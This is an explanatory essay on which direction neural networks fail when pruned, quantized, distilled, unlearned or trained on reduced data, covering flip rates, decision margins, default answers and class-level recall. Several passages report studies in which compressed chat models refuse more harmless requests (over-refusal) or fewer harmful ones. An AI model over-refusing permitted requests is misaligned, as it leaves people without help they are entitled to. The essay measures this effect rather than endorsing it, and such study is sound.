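# Which Way Models Fail When Capacity or Data Is Removed

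## What is removed, and what counts as a direction of failure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, such as images with the right labels or text with the right next word. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, have billions of weights. People often remove part of a model, or part of the data behind it, and hope that the rest still works. They may do this because a phone has too little memory for the full model, because a rights holder wants some material removed, or because the training set holds more text than the budget allows them to process.

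The reduced model makes some mistakes that the full one would not. These may be random, or they may lean in a predictable direction, such as toward the most common answer, a stock reply, refusing requests or granting them. The difference matters for safety because developers usually test one version of a chat model while many people use another. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that the versions on laptops and phones are mostly compressed copies, often made by a third party, and that users assume these copies still refuse the same requests.

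### Five operations

The practitioner survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists quantization, pruning and distillation as the most common ways to compress a model. Unlearning and data reduction serve other purposes, but unlearning also removes something the model had learned, and data reduction leaves it with less to learn from.

Pruning removes weights, the parameters that multiply a unit's inputs. An engineer picks the weights that seem to matter least, often those closest to zero, and sets them to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) write t = 0.9 for a network that has lost 90% of its weights. Suppose a unit computes 0.9a + 0.02b − 0.7c from three inputs. Removing the weight closest to zero leaves 0.9a − 0.7c. If all three inputs equal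 1, the output falls from 0.22 to 0.20, but if b is 20 and the others are still 1, it falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Pruning can also remove larger parts of a model. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) lists rows and columns of the weight matrices, attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another) and whole layers. A layer usually adds f(x) to its input x, so deleting the layer lets x pass through unchanged.

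Quantization keeps every weight but removes precision by storing each one in fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale s, and sometimes an offset μ, for each block. Its older formats use blocks of 32 weights, according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026). Each weight becomes s·q + μ, where q is one of the 16 four-bit codes. With a scale of 0.1, no offset and codes from −8 to 7, the weights 0.23, −0.41 and 0.07 become 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. If the same block also holds a weight of 7, the scale has to grow to 1, and all three round to zero.

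The scales and offsets also take up space, so a "4-bit" model uses more than 4 bits per weight. In Kaya's default format, where 64 weights share a scale and an offset, each weight takes 4.5 bits. With groups of 32, it takes 5. A build is one compressed copy of a model, made with one method and one setting, and popular models have many builds. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers and companies have published hundreds of builds of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

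Distillation reduces size by training one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger network, the teacher. If the teacher gives a photograph 70% for "wolf", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "fox", the student is trained to match all three numbers, whereas ordinary training would supply only the label "wolf". *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical set-up, with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and a training loss that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The teacher is unchanged, but the student does not learn what it is too small to hold or what the distillation examples leave out. The technique is common in released models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, describes the rival Qwen 3 models as distilled from Qwen's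 largest.

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains examples of the knowledge to keep. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to the right town when a user asks where a certain novelist was born. Further training on the forget set lowers that probability to 5%, while training on the retain set preserves the model's answers about other novelists. Because probabilities sum to one, the other 85 points must shift to other responses, but lowering the probability of the right town doesn't determine whether they go to another town, "I don't know", or gibberish.

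Data reduction removes examples before a model trains on them. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, used 50,000 of the 21,972,791 prompts in one collection of mathematics problems, or about one in 440, for its first round of training. Engineers may choose what to keep at random, by a score, or with a filter against unwanted material. Keeping a random tenth of a set with 9,000 common and 1,000 rare examples roughly preserves the nine-to-one ratio but leaves only about 100 rare examples. A filter can change the ratio. For example, a filter that discards every text about weapons also discards texts in which somebody declines to help build a weapon.

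Engineers often combine these operations, for example by distilling a model and then quantizing the student. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the order matters, because each step changes the model that the next step works on.

### How many, where, and into what

How many decisions change, which inputs are affected, and what the wrong answers are need to be considered separately. The number of changed decisions doesn't show a direction of failure. If a compressed chat model refuses fifty requests that the original granted and grants fifty that the original refused, a hundred decisions change but the overall refusal rate stays the same. Failure has a direction when mistakes are concentrated on certain inputs or when the wrong answers favor certain outputs. One can happen without the other. For example, a classifier might fail mainly on rare bird species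 but spread its wrong labels evenly over all the other species.

A flip is a decision that differs between the original and the changed model, and the flip rate is the share of decisions that flip. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) introduced the term for compressed language models. Studies differ in what they count as one decision. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares the two models' top choice for each next token (a word or piece of a word) after identical text. Kaya compares the labels a judge gives to the models' whole replies, and calls the share that changes "churn".

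The net shift is the change in a rate after flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that, out of N requests, a flip toward refusal and b flip away from it. Then

flip rate = (a + b) / N, and net shift = (a − b) / N.

Fifty flips each way among 1,000 requests give a flip rate of 10% and a net shift of zero.

Whether a decision flips depends on its margin, which is how far the winning answer's score lies above the runner-up's. Felicio measures it as the difference between the answers' log probabilities. A model that gives 45% to answer A and 40% to answer B has a margin of about 0.12, while one that gives them 90% and 5% has a margin of about 2.89. Compression that shifts the gap by 0.5 towards B flips the first decision but not the second, and a shift towards A flips neither.

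Recall is the share of a class's items that the model labels correctly. A comparison of recall class by class shows where the damage falls, which overall accuracy can hide almost completely. Consider 1,000 test items, 900 from a majority class (the "head" of the data) and 100 from a rare one (the "tail"):

| | Original | Compressed copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority items labelled correctly | 882 of 900 (98%) | 891 of 900 (99%) | +1 point |
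| Rare items labelled correctly | 80 of 100 (80%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | −15 points |
| Overall accuracy | 96.2% | 95.6% | −0.6 points |
| Items labelled "majority" | 902 | 926 | +24 items |

The drop in accuracy amounts to only six more errors in a thousand, but the rare class loses 15 points of recall. The number of "majority" labels rises from 902 to 926, and 35 of those 926 are given to rare items. Hooker and colleagues subtract overall accuracy from each class's recall before they compare models, so that an even decline across all classes does not count as unequal treatment. On that scale, the rare class loses 14.4 points and the majority class gains 1.6.

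The table shows a net shift of 2.4 points toward "majority", but not the flip rate. At least 24 items flipped, and if exactly 24 did, all of them flipped toward "majority" and the flip rate is 2.4%. But 40 flips toward "majority" and 16 away from it would produce the same rows, with a flip rate of 5.6%. Only an item-by-item comparison of the two models can tell these cases apart.

"Direction" also has a narrower use in this literature. Nikolić and colleagues divide flips into "leapfrogs", where the compressed model is right and the original wrong, and "drops", where it is the other way round. With vol for the number of both together and f for the share that are leapfrogs,

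new score = old score + vol · (2f − 1) / N.

In the 24-flip version of the example, 9 flips help (leapfrogs) and 15 hurt (drops). The share that help, f, is therefore 0.375, and the formula gives the same loss of 0.6 points. But f doesn't show that all 24 flips, including the 9 helpful ones, go toward "majority". A gain in recall for one class can therefore come from the same bias that ruins recall for another.

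### Default answers

In the example "majority" looks like a default answer: an output that a model gives largely regardless of the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, give the idea an exact form. Their "optimal constant solution" is the single output f that minimises the average training loss,

(1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct output for example i and L is the penalty for answering f instead. It is the best guess open to a network that must ignore its input. For a classifier with the usual loss, the solution is the list of class frequencies, so 90% and 10% if the training data had the same split as the test items above. A network that had to pick one label on that basis would pick "majority" every time. Kang, Setlur and colleagues had unfamiliar inputs in mind, however, and compression leaves the input as it was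 and weakens the network. The same default need not apply.

A small part of the training data can set a language model's default answer to unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct letters were evenly spread, except that questions beyond the model's knowledge had only B or C as their target. The model then defaulted to B or C on unfamiliar questions. In a companion experiment with trivia questions, the target for unfamiliar items was "I don't know", and that phrase became the default. Answer counts over the whole training set would have predicted either default poorly.

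### Why refusal is harder to predict

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates refusals based on harm, law or privacy from those based on inability, such as a missing skill or an unknown fact. The two can sound alike, and a damaged model that has only lost some knowledge may produce more refusals based on inability. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. A common test uses harmless questions worded like dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses this test among others.

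Refusal rates are needed for both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a compressed model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests where the original refused 85, and 10 of 100 harmless requests where the original refused 5. The compressed model has become more likely to refuse both kinds of request and no better at telling them apart, although the first rate alone would suggest it had become safer.

The training labels give the frequency of a majority class. People outside the developer usually can't look up the frequency of refusals, because the example conversations that teach a model to refuse are mostly proprietary, as von Recum and colleagues note. *Tulu 3* is an exception, but even its open data leaves the frequency unclear. Of its 939,344 prompts for the first round of training, 110,983, or about 12%, fall under "safety and non-compliance", but this counts prompts by category and not the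 replies that refuse. It is also unclear which frequency would matter. Refusal is presumably the minority answer over all requests but may well be the majority answer among requests that look dangerous, so a drift toward "the most frequent answer" could mean fewer refusals or more.

Models also learn refusal late. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, which produces a "base model". Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples, then turns it into an assistant, and most of the deliberate teaching of refusal happens there. That teaching may not happen all at once, since *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that models usually learn to decline for lack of knowledge and to decline for safety at different stages and from different data. A habit learned in the last stage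 of training might be less firmly encoded in the weights than one learned in the first, but this is a conjecture and doesn't yet establish anything about pruning or rounding.

"Late" also needs qualifying. *base llms refuse too*, a LessWrong post, tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data may explain some of the base models' refusals, but the data for one of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, predates ChatGPT. Other researchers deliberately include refusals in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant declines, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when such material is introduced.

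A model can also refuse in part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking toward "safe completions", which aim at a safe reply and may help in part. Kaya's judge therefore sorts replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent. The incoherent label is especially important for damaged models, because gibberish lowers the compliance rate just as a refusal does, so reporting only compliance can make a broken model look cautious.

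### The candidate defaults

Four outputs are plausible destinations for the answers of a weakened model, and each would leave a different trace.

- The most frequent class in the training data. Recall falls for rare classes, and the number of majority labels rises, as in the 1,000-item example.
- A favoured answer position. In a multiple-choice test the model picks, say, option A more and more often. Reordering the options exposes the habit, because the letter stays the same while the content behind it changes.
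- The model's behaviour before fine-tuning. A compressed assistant follows instructions less well and refuses less. It need not stop refusing altogether: with the averages from *base llms refuse too*, a complete return to the base model would take refusals from 90% down to 48%.
- Refusal itself. The model falls back on a stock apology whenever its grip on the request weakens, and refusals rise for harmful and harmless requests alike.

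When a chat model reverts to its behavior before fine-tuning, its refusal rate moves in the opposite direction from when it starts refusing more often. If some models fail one way and some the other, the average change in refusal rate can be near zero even though every model's rate has shifted.

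## What theory predicts, and how decision margins move in practice

A classifier with two classes and a single score is enough to show how a weakened model can come to favour one answer. Let a positive score mean "majority" and a negative score "rare", and let

score = log prior odds + evidence.

The prior odds are the ratio of majority items to rare ones. If the majority class is nine times as common, the natural log of the prior odds is 2.20, and the classifier adds that to every score. The rest of the score is the evidence from the particular input. A rare item with evidence −3 scores −0.80, and the classifier labels it correctly because the score is negative. A majority item with equally strong evidence, +3, scores 5.20, so its margin is 5.20 while the rare item's is only 0.80.

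Suppose compression weakens the evidence to 0.7 of its original strength and leaves the prior unchanged. The rare item's score becomes 2.20 − 2.10 = +0.10, so its label flips to "majority". The majority item's score drops to 4.30, and it keeps its label. Only items with original evidence between −2.20 and −3.14 change labels, and they all change to "majority". If the evidence vanished, every score would be 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% probability of "majority" and is the optimal constant solution for this data.

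Noise, by contrast, leaves the prior and the evidence at full strength but adds a random error to each score. If that error has mean zero and standard deviation 1, the rare item flips whenever the error exceeds 0.80, which happens about 21% of the time. The majority item flips only if the error falls below −5.20, which has about a one in ten million chance. Although the noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score, among items like these two it flips almost only those in the rare class.

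Real classes contain easy and hard items, which changes part of this result. Let the evidence for majority items follow a bell curve around +3 and the evidence for rare items one around −3, both with variance 6, the spread at which the scores are correct log odds. For 900 majority and 100 rare items, the expected results are:

| | Original | Evidence × 0.7 | Noise, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
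| Recall, majority class | 98.3% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Recall, rare class | 62.8% | 47.7% | 61.9% |
| Items labelled "majority" | 922 | 947 | 916 |

Weaker evidence lowers the rare class's recall by 15 points and adds 25 majority labels. The noise flips the labels of about 12 of the 100 rare items and 15 of the 900 majority items, so a rare item is still about seven times as likely to flip. But many of the rare items that flip were mislabeled before. The number of majority labels falls by six because scores are denser just on the majority side of the boundary than just on the rare side, so random errors move more items out of the majority side than into it. For small noise with variance σ², the share of majority labels changes by roughly −½σ²·p′(0), where p′(0) is the slope of the score density at the boundary.

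Noise can thus concentrate mistakes on rare inputs without making the model default to the majority label. A drift toward that label requires a more systematic change, such as the evidence from the input weakening while the prior stays the same.

### Why rare groups are more exposed

A real network has millions of weights, and compression changes many of them at once. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derive a limit on the damage to each group in the data. They write R(a) for the group's added loss, meaning its average loss after pruning minus its average loss before. Then

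R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · d + ½ · λₐ · d² + terms of order d³.

Here d is the distance between the old and new weights. The gradient gₐ describes how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move, and ‖gₐ‖ is its length. λₐ is the largest curvature, or how quickly that slope can grow. The formula uses a standard second-order approximation of the loss and assumes that the weight change points in the most harmful direction.

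All groups share the same d, so any difference between their limits comes from gradient and curvature. With d = 0.5, a group with gradient length 0.1 and curvature 2 has a limit of 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. A group with gradient length 0.9 and curvature 8 has a limit of 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45.

Small groups tend to have longer gradients because training stops at a minimum of the total loss, where the groups' average gradients, weighted by group size, sum to zero. With 900 majority and 100 rare examples, the rare group's gradient must be nine times as long as the majority's. Tran and colleagues state that the smaller of any two groups has the longer gradient. Cancellation guarantees this only when the data has just two groups, but their measurements on a set of face photographs show the same trend across five.

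The gradient also grows with the group's errors. Rare groups usually have more errors, in part because a network may have to memorise unusual examples one by one. Curvature depends on the margin. For a two-class model, Tran and colleagues bound the curvature by an average that includes f(1 − f), where f is the probability that the model gives to one class. f(1 − f) peaks at 0.25 when f is 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when f is 0.99. In the log-odds example, it is about 0.21 for the rare item and 0.005 for the majority item, a fortyfold difference.

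Their experiment used a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained to predict the ethnicity label of each photograph. They pruned it by removing the weights closest to zero at increasing rates, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Accuracy for the largest group, "White" (42% of the images), hardly changed with pruning and even rose at the highest rates. Accuracy for the smallest group, "Others" (7%), was much lower from the start and fell drastically.

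The actual harm can be smaller than this upper limit, or absent, because a real weight change rarely points in the worst direction. At high pruning rates, d is no longer small, so the terms that the formula omits can dominate. If a weight error is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, the gradient term averages to zero. The curvature term remains, now as an average over all directions instead of the largest value, and it still favours groups far from the boundary. The limit also does not distinguish between a rare group losing accuracy to another rare group and losing it to the majority, because the added loss would look the same.

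### Fading signals and the constant answer

Kang and colleagues, who defined the optimal constant solution, propose how a network could arrive at it. Across eight image and text datasets, they found that the further a test set was from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to that constant. They then studied small networks that classify handwritten digits and everyday objects. As they rotated the images or added noise, the product of weights and features in the later layers shrank.

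Their explanation is that training makes each layer's weights respond strongly to a limited set of feature patterns, the ones common in training. Unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that lie partly outside that set, so each layer passes on less of the signal. The biases, constants that a network adds regardless of the input, keep their full size and come to dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone, it closely matched the optimal constant solution.

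Networks trained to predict both a value and its uncertainty gave a larger uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. A simpler explanation, that the network's outputs merely get smaller, would not account for this. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network.

This is the log-odds example with fading evidence and an intact prior. Compression, however, changes the weights that carry the constants forward, so the constants may no longer add up to the best constant answer. The signal may not fade either. Rounding raises some weights and lowers others, and there is no obvious reason for these errors to weaken the response to familiar inputs layer after layer. Pruning is closer to the mechanism because it only removes connections, but some of those connections may have been suppressing a wrong answer.

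Deleting whole layers can greatly shrink a model's margins while leaving most of its decisions unchanged. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) deleted the top eight of 28 layers from Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. Margins shrank to roughly a tenth, but only 2.4% of the decisions on their synthetic test items changed.

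In the log-odds example, multiplying the whole score by 0.7, prior included, moves the rare item from −0.80 to −0.56. Its label stays the same because a positive multiplier cannot change a score's sign. The reversion that Kang and colleagues describe changes labels only where the signal weakens relative to the constants, and a flatter output alone does not show that this has happened.

### Flips happen at small margins

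If rounding adds noise to the scores, flips should cluster among decisions that were close to begin with. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this on reward models, which score a chat model's replies so that training or selection can favour the better ones. The margin m between two replies is the difference between their scores. If quantization adds a bell-curve error with standard deviation σ to that difference, then

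probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A preference with a margin of half σ flips 31% of the time. At 2σ the probability is 2.3%, and at 4σ it is 0.003%. Shewale and colleagues measured σ directly from the scores before and after quantization and did not fit it to the flips.

They examined 30 combinations of a reward model and a 4-bit quantization method, and in each, 88.9% to 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ. Margins were that small for 24.9% of all decisions by a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0% by one with 8 billion, and the smaller model flipped far more often. The formula is better at locating flips than at counting them, because it predicted too many in all 30 cases, typically by 20 to 45%.

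The formula did worse on judges that write out a verdict. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with one of the methods, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of those flips occurred at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where bell-curve noise should cause almost none. The changes that flip such a judge's verdicts therefore either have larger extremes than bell-curve noise or depend on the margin.

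In other kinds of decision, flips are also concentrated among the uncertain cases. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a model called Clef-flash gave its top answer less than 70% probability on 16.3% of the test questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the build. One 4-bit build also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the original had given at least 90% probability. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports that a small image classifier with 6-bit weights had a flip rate of 16.9% near the boundary, against 3.4% overall. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied social bias in 50 quantized language models and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

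In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), training classifiers with softened or partly wrong labels changed their median margin by up to a factor of five, but changed the amount of noise they tolerated by at most 16%. That study scales margins by the typical size of a score, whereas Shewale and colleagues divide them by the noise that quantization adds to the decision. Training that widens the gap between scores may also increase the errors. A margin can therefore rank items within one network by risk, but comparing two networks also requires measuring their noise.

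### Shrinkage, offset or noise

Margins could change in a more orderly way than the noise account suggests. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks them. As Khan and Tiwari summarise the proposal, a margin m becomes approximately

m′ = c · m + b,

with c usually below one, and the fitted line predicts flip rates in 16 language models. Kaya adds from the same study that the margins shrink instead of gaining random noise, and that the effect differs between kinds of decision.

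The slope c and the offset b affect decisions differently. With c = 0.7 and b = 0, margins of 5.20 and 0.80 shrink to 3.64 and 0.56, and neither decision flips. The second decision flips once b falls below −0.56. Shrinkage alone therefore lowers a model's confidence without changing its answers, and flips require an offset or scatter around the line.

Fitting a single line to all items can hide a bias toward one class. In the log-odds example, when only the evidence shrinks to 0.7 of its original size, items labelled "rare" follow m′ = 0.7m − 0.66, while items labelled "majority" follow m′ = 0.7m + 0.66. The rare items lose margin from both the scaling and the offset, while the offset restores some of the margin that the majority items lose. A test for a default answer therefore has to fit a separate line for each original answer.

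Khan and Tiwari checked the shrinkage account on Laya. They measured how far the log probability of the original model's preferred option lay above that of the best other option, before and after compression. They fitted a line to a random half of 1,494 synthetic items and used it to predict the flips in the other half.

| Change to the model | Slope c | Offset b | Scatter (standard deviation) | Flips observed | Flips predicted |
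|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 6-bit weights | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3-bit weights | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Top 4 layers deleted | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% | 11.6% |

Rounding hardly shrinks the margins, since the slope stays between 0.95 and 1.01. Instead, the preferred option loses a roughly constant amount, which reaches 1.23 at 3 bits, and the scatter grows faster than this offset. At 4 bits, a decision with a margin of 1 has about a 33% chance of flipping if the scatter follows a bell curve. Without the offset the chance would be about 22%, so scatter accounts for most of the risk even here.

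The line does not describe layer deletion. Deleting four layers gives an offset of −1.31, close to that of 3-bit rounding, but flips only 0.4% of decisions, compared with 15.3% for rounding. The losses must fall mainly on decisions whose margins are large enough to absorb them, and a single line with the same scatter everywhere cannot represent that. Layer deletion and rounding may therefore need separate theories, even when both reduce a model to the same size.

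Felicio finds no downward offset in the margin between the two leading tokens at fragile positions, where the original model's choice was close and an offset would matter most. Across 372 compressed or perturbed copies, the median share of downward moves was 0.504, and no family of methods departed from an even split. Pruning, rounding and the other standard methods moved margins about as much as random Gaussian noise with a comparable effect on the output. Layer removal and the compression of a model's working memory moved them somewhat less.

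*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) supports the even split in a different type of language model, which fills in many positions of a text in parallel. It examined two such models with 4-bit weights and activations. Among decisions with margins below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other. A consistent push against the original choice would have flipped clearly more than half.

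Part of the conflict may come from how the studies define a margin. Felicio follows the same two tokens before and after compression. Khan and Tiwari compare the original winner with whichever other option scores highest afterwards. Suppose a winner has two equally strong rivals, and compression adds independent errors with standard deviation 1 to the rivals' scores. The higher of the two scores will then be 0.56 above their original level on average, because it is the larger of two random draws. The winner's measured margin therefore shrinks by 0.56 on average, even though the errors are not biased towards any option.

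Laya's stored probabilities also have a floor of 0.0001, which caps every margin at about 9.2. A margin already at the cap can only fall. Both effects can occur without rounding being biased against the original answer, but it is unclear how much of the 1.23 they explain.

There is also evidence of smaller margins in language models. *HiFA4* (2026) quantized part of the attention calculation directly to 4 bits and compared the gap between the top two answers on two question sets. The gaps narrowed even on questions that every version answered correctly. A variant that handles extreme values better narrowed them less. This comparison cannot distinguish shrinkage from an offset, but it suggests that the loss of margin depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits.

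Felicio's account of flip rates does not need the average margin to fall at all. If shifts are as often up as down, and independent of the margin, then

flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ(0) · average size of the shift,

where ρ(0) is the density of decisions at a margin of zero. The factor of one half is there because only shifts toward the boundary can cause a flip. If 10% of decisions lie within each unit of margin close to zero and the average shift is 0.4, about 2% of decisions flip.

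A related measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. A change from 45%, 40% and 15% to 40%, 45% and 15% has a total variation of 0.05. Across 802 copies of 19 language models, Felicio found that the flip rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of flip rate to total variation of 1.05. Khan and Tiwari found a ratio of 0.92 for rounding on familiar kinds of item. For layer deletion the ratio was 0.07, because the probabilities changed a lot but most decisions did not.

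An average total variation of 0.05 thus suggests that about one decision in twenty changed but, like the flip rate, gives no direction.

### Where the flipped decisions go

When noise changes a close decision, the model usually picks the option that had ranked second. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) uses this to explain the mistakes that agents (language models that call software tools to carry out a task) make after quantization. Quantization mostly made the agents repeat their existing mistakes more often. The failure patterns before and after had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. One model, Gemma-4, already tended to invent plausible tool names, and it did so more often after quantization.

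The direction of failure therefore depends on the input, rather than always being toward a single default answer. A model may mislabel a rare bird as the common species it resembles, and an agent may replace a correct tool call with a similar one to a tool that doesn't exist. The majority class will often be the runner-up for a rare item, because the prior raises its score on every input. But when two rare classes resemble each other more than either resembles the majority class, noise mostly makes the model confuse those two.

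The balance of flips also depends on how many decisions start on each side of the boundary. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model with round-to-nearest quantization, Shewale and colleagues report 258 flips from right to wrong and 110 from wrong to right. The original model had about 2,613 right answers and 372 wrong ones, so about 10% of the right answers flipped and 30% of the wrong ones. Each wrong answer was three times as likely to flip, but more flips went from right to wrong because the model started with so many more right answers.

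Shewale and colleagues also found that margins contracted, and that accounting for the contraction did not improve predictions of which decisions would flip. On mathematics problems with persuasive wrong solutions, round-to-nearest quantization made reward models with fewer than 8 billion parameters easier to fool, with 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. This method also caused more harmful than helpful flips in a second family of models, but NF4, another 4-bit method, caused more helpful than harmful ones. A theory based only on the margins and the size of the noise cannot explain that reversal.

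### Why the sign stays open for refusal

The noise account predicts that a model's refusal rate will fall on some tests and rise on others. Suppose a chat model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and noise flips 3% of the refusals and 15% of the other replies. The model loses 27 refusals and gains 15, so its refusal rate falls by 1.2 points. Now suppose it refuses 100 of 1,000 harmless requests, and noise flips 15% of the refusals and 3% of the other replies. It loses 15 refusals and gains 27, so the rate rises by 1.2 points. On a test of borderline requests, with about as many close refusals as close grants, the rate may hardly change. Noise of this kind makes the model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but a test with only one type of request shows only part of that effect.

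If we knew the constant part of a chat model's refusal score, we could better predict which way the model would drift as evidence fades. It would drift toward refusing if the constant part favours refusal, and toward complying if it does not. A bird classifier's constant part can be worked out by counting its labels. A chat model acquires its equivalent over several stages of training, and counting refusals in the data would not reveal it, for the same reasons that "the most frequent answer" is ambiguous for requests. Gradient lengths and margins could show which requests are vulnerable, but not which answer the model favours.

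The noise account also treats each decision's error as a separate draw. A build contains one fixed set of rounding errors, and similar requests pass through many of the same weights. It is better to write the shift in request i's refusal score as

shiftᵢ = u + eᵢ,

where u is common to all requests in one build and eᵢ varies from request to request. The individual errors may average to zero while u does not. If the density of requests near the boundary is 0.2 per unit of score, a common shift of +0.3 raises the refusal rate by about 6 points, and a shift of −0.3 lowers it by about 6. Over many possible builds the average could be zero, but a person uses only one of them.

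Felicio's even split is compatible with such a shift. The study pools next-token choices across ordinary text, mathematics and exam questions, so shifts in different kinds of choice can cancel out. A shift in one narrow kind, such as whether to open a reply with an apology, would barely change the pooled result. Refusal may be unusually susceptible to a common shift because many refusals seem to depend on the same internal signal. Kaya found significant shifts in opposite directions in two chat models at 4-bit precision, while artificial weight errors of matched size produced an average shift close to zero.

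A refusal also involves more than one decision, because the model generates a reply token by token and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A choice between two nearly tied tokens at the start, such as "I" and "Here", can determine whether the model refuses or answers in full, while a later flip between two synonyms usually doesn't change the substance. The flip rate per token counts both equally. To predict refusals, even an exact theory of token margins would also need to explain which early choices commit the model to refusing.

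Quantization can move small models in either direction. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 250 harmless requests before and after 4-bit quantization. Over-refusal rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B but fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from the same family. It rose by 5.2 points in Llama-3.2-1B and fell by 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. The average over all models went from 18.6% to 19.1%.

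## Controlled experiments on pruned and quantized classifiers

The direction of failure is easier to measure in a classifier than in a chat model, because experimenters know the correct labels and the class frequencies.

Hooker and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind in 2019. They trained classifiers on three sets of images, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of animals and everyday objects. For pruning, they gradually removed the smallest weights during training until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were gone. For quantization, they trained full networks and then stored the weights in 16 or 8 bits. They trained 30 networks from different random starting points for each setting, because even networks trained in the same way differ somewhat.

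For each class, they had 30 values of recall minus overall accuracy from the original networks and 30 from the compressed ones. They compared the two sets with Welch's t-test, which estimates how likely a difference in means this large would be by chance, and counted a class as affected if that probability was 0.05 or less.

| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Affected classes | Images with a changed collective answer |
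|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | | |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At this threshold, chance would mark about 50 of 1,000 unaffected classes, so the counts of 58 and 68 are barely above noise. The count of 637 at 90% sparsity is far above it. Some of the affected classes gained recall, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so a small number of classes accounted for most of the damage. Rarity can't be the main reason, because ImageNet has roughly the same number of training images for most classes.

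Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization affects classes more evenly than pruning. This holds when 8-bit weights are compared with 90% sparsity, but those networks also differ by almost four points in accuracy. At the same accuracy of 76.46%, fixed-point quantization affected 119 classes and pruning only 68. How evenly classes are affected may therefore depend more on how much accuracy is lost than on the compression method.

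### Images that change their label

The last column of the table counts what Hooker and colleagues call pruning-identified exemplars, or PIEs. A test image is a PIE if the most frequent label among the 30 original networks differs from the most frequent label among the 30 compressed ones, whether or not either label is correct.

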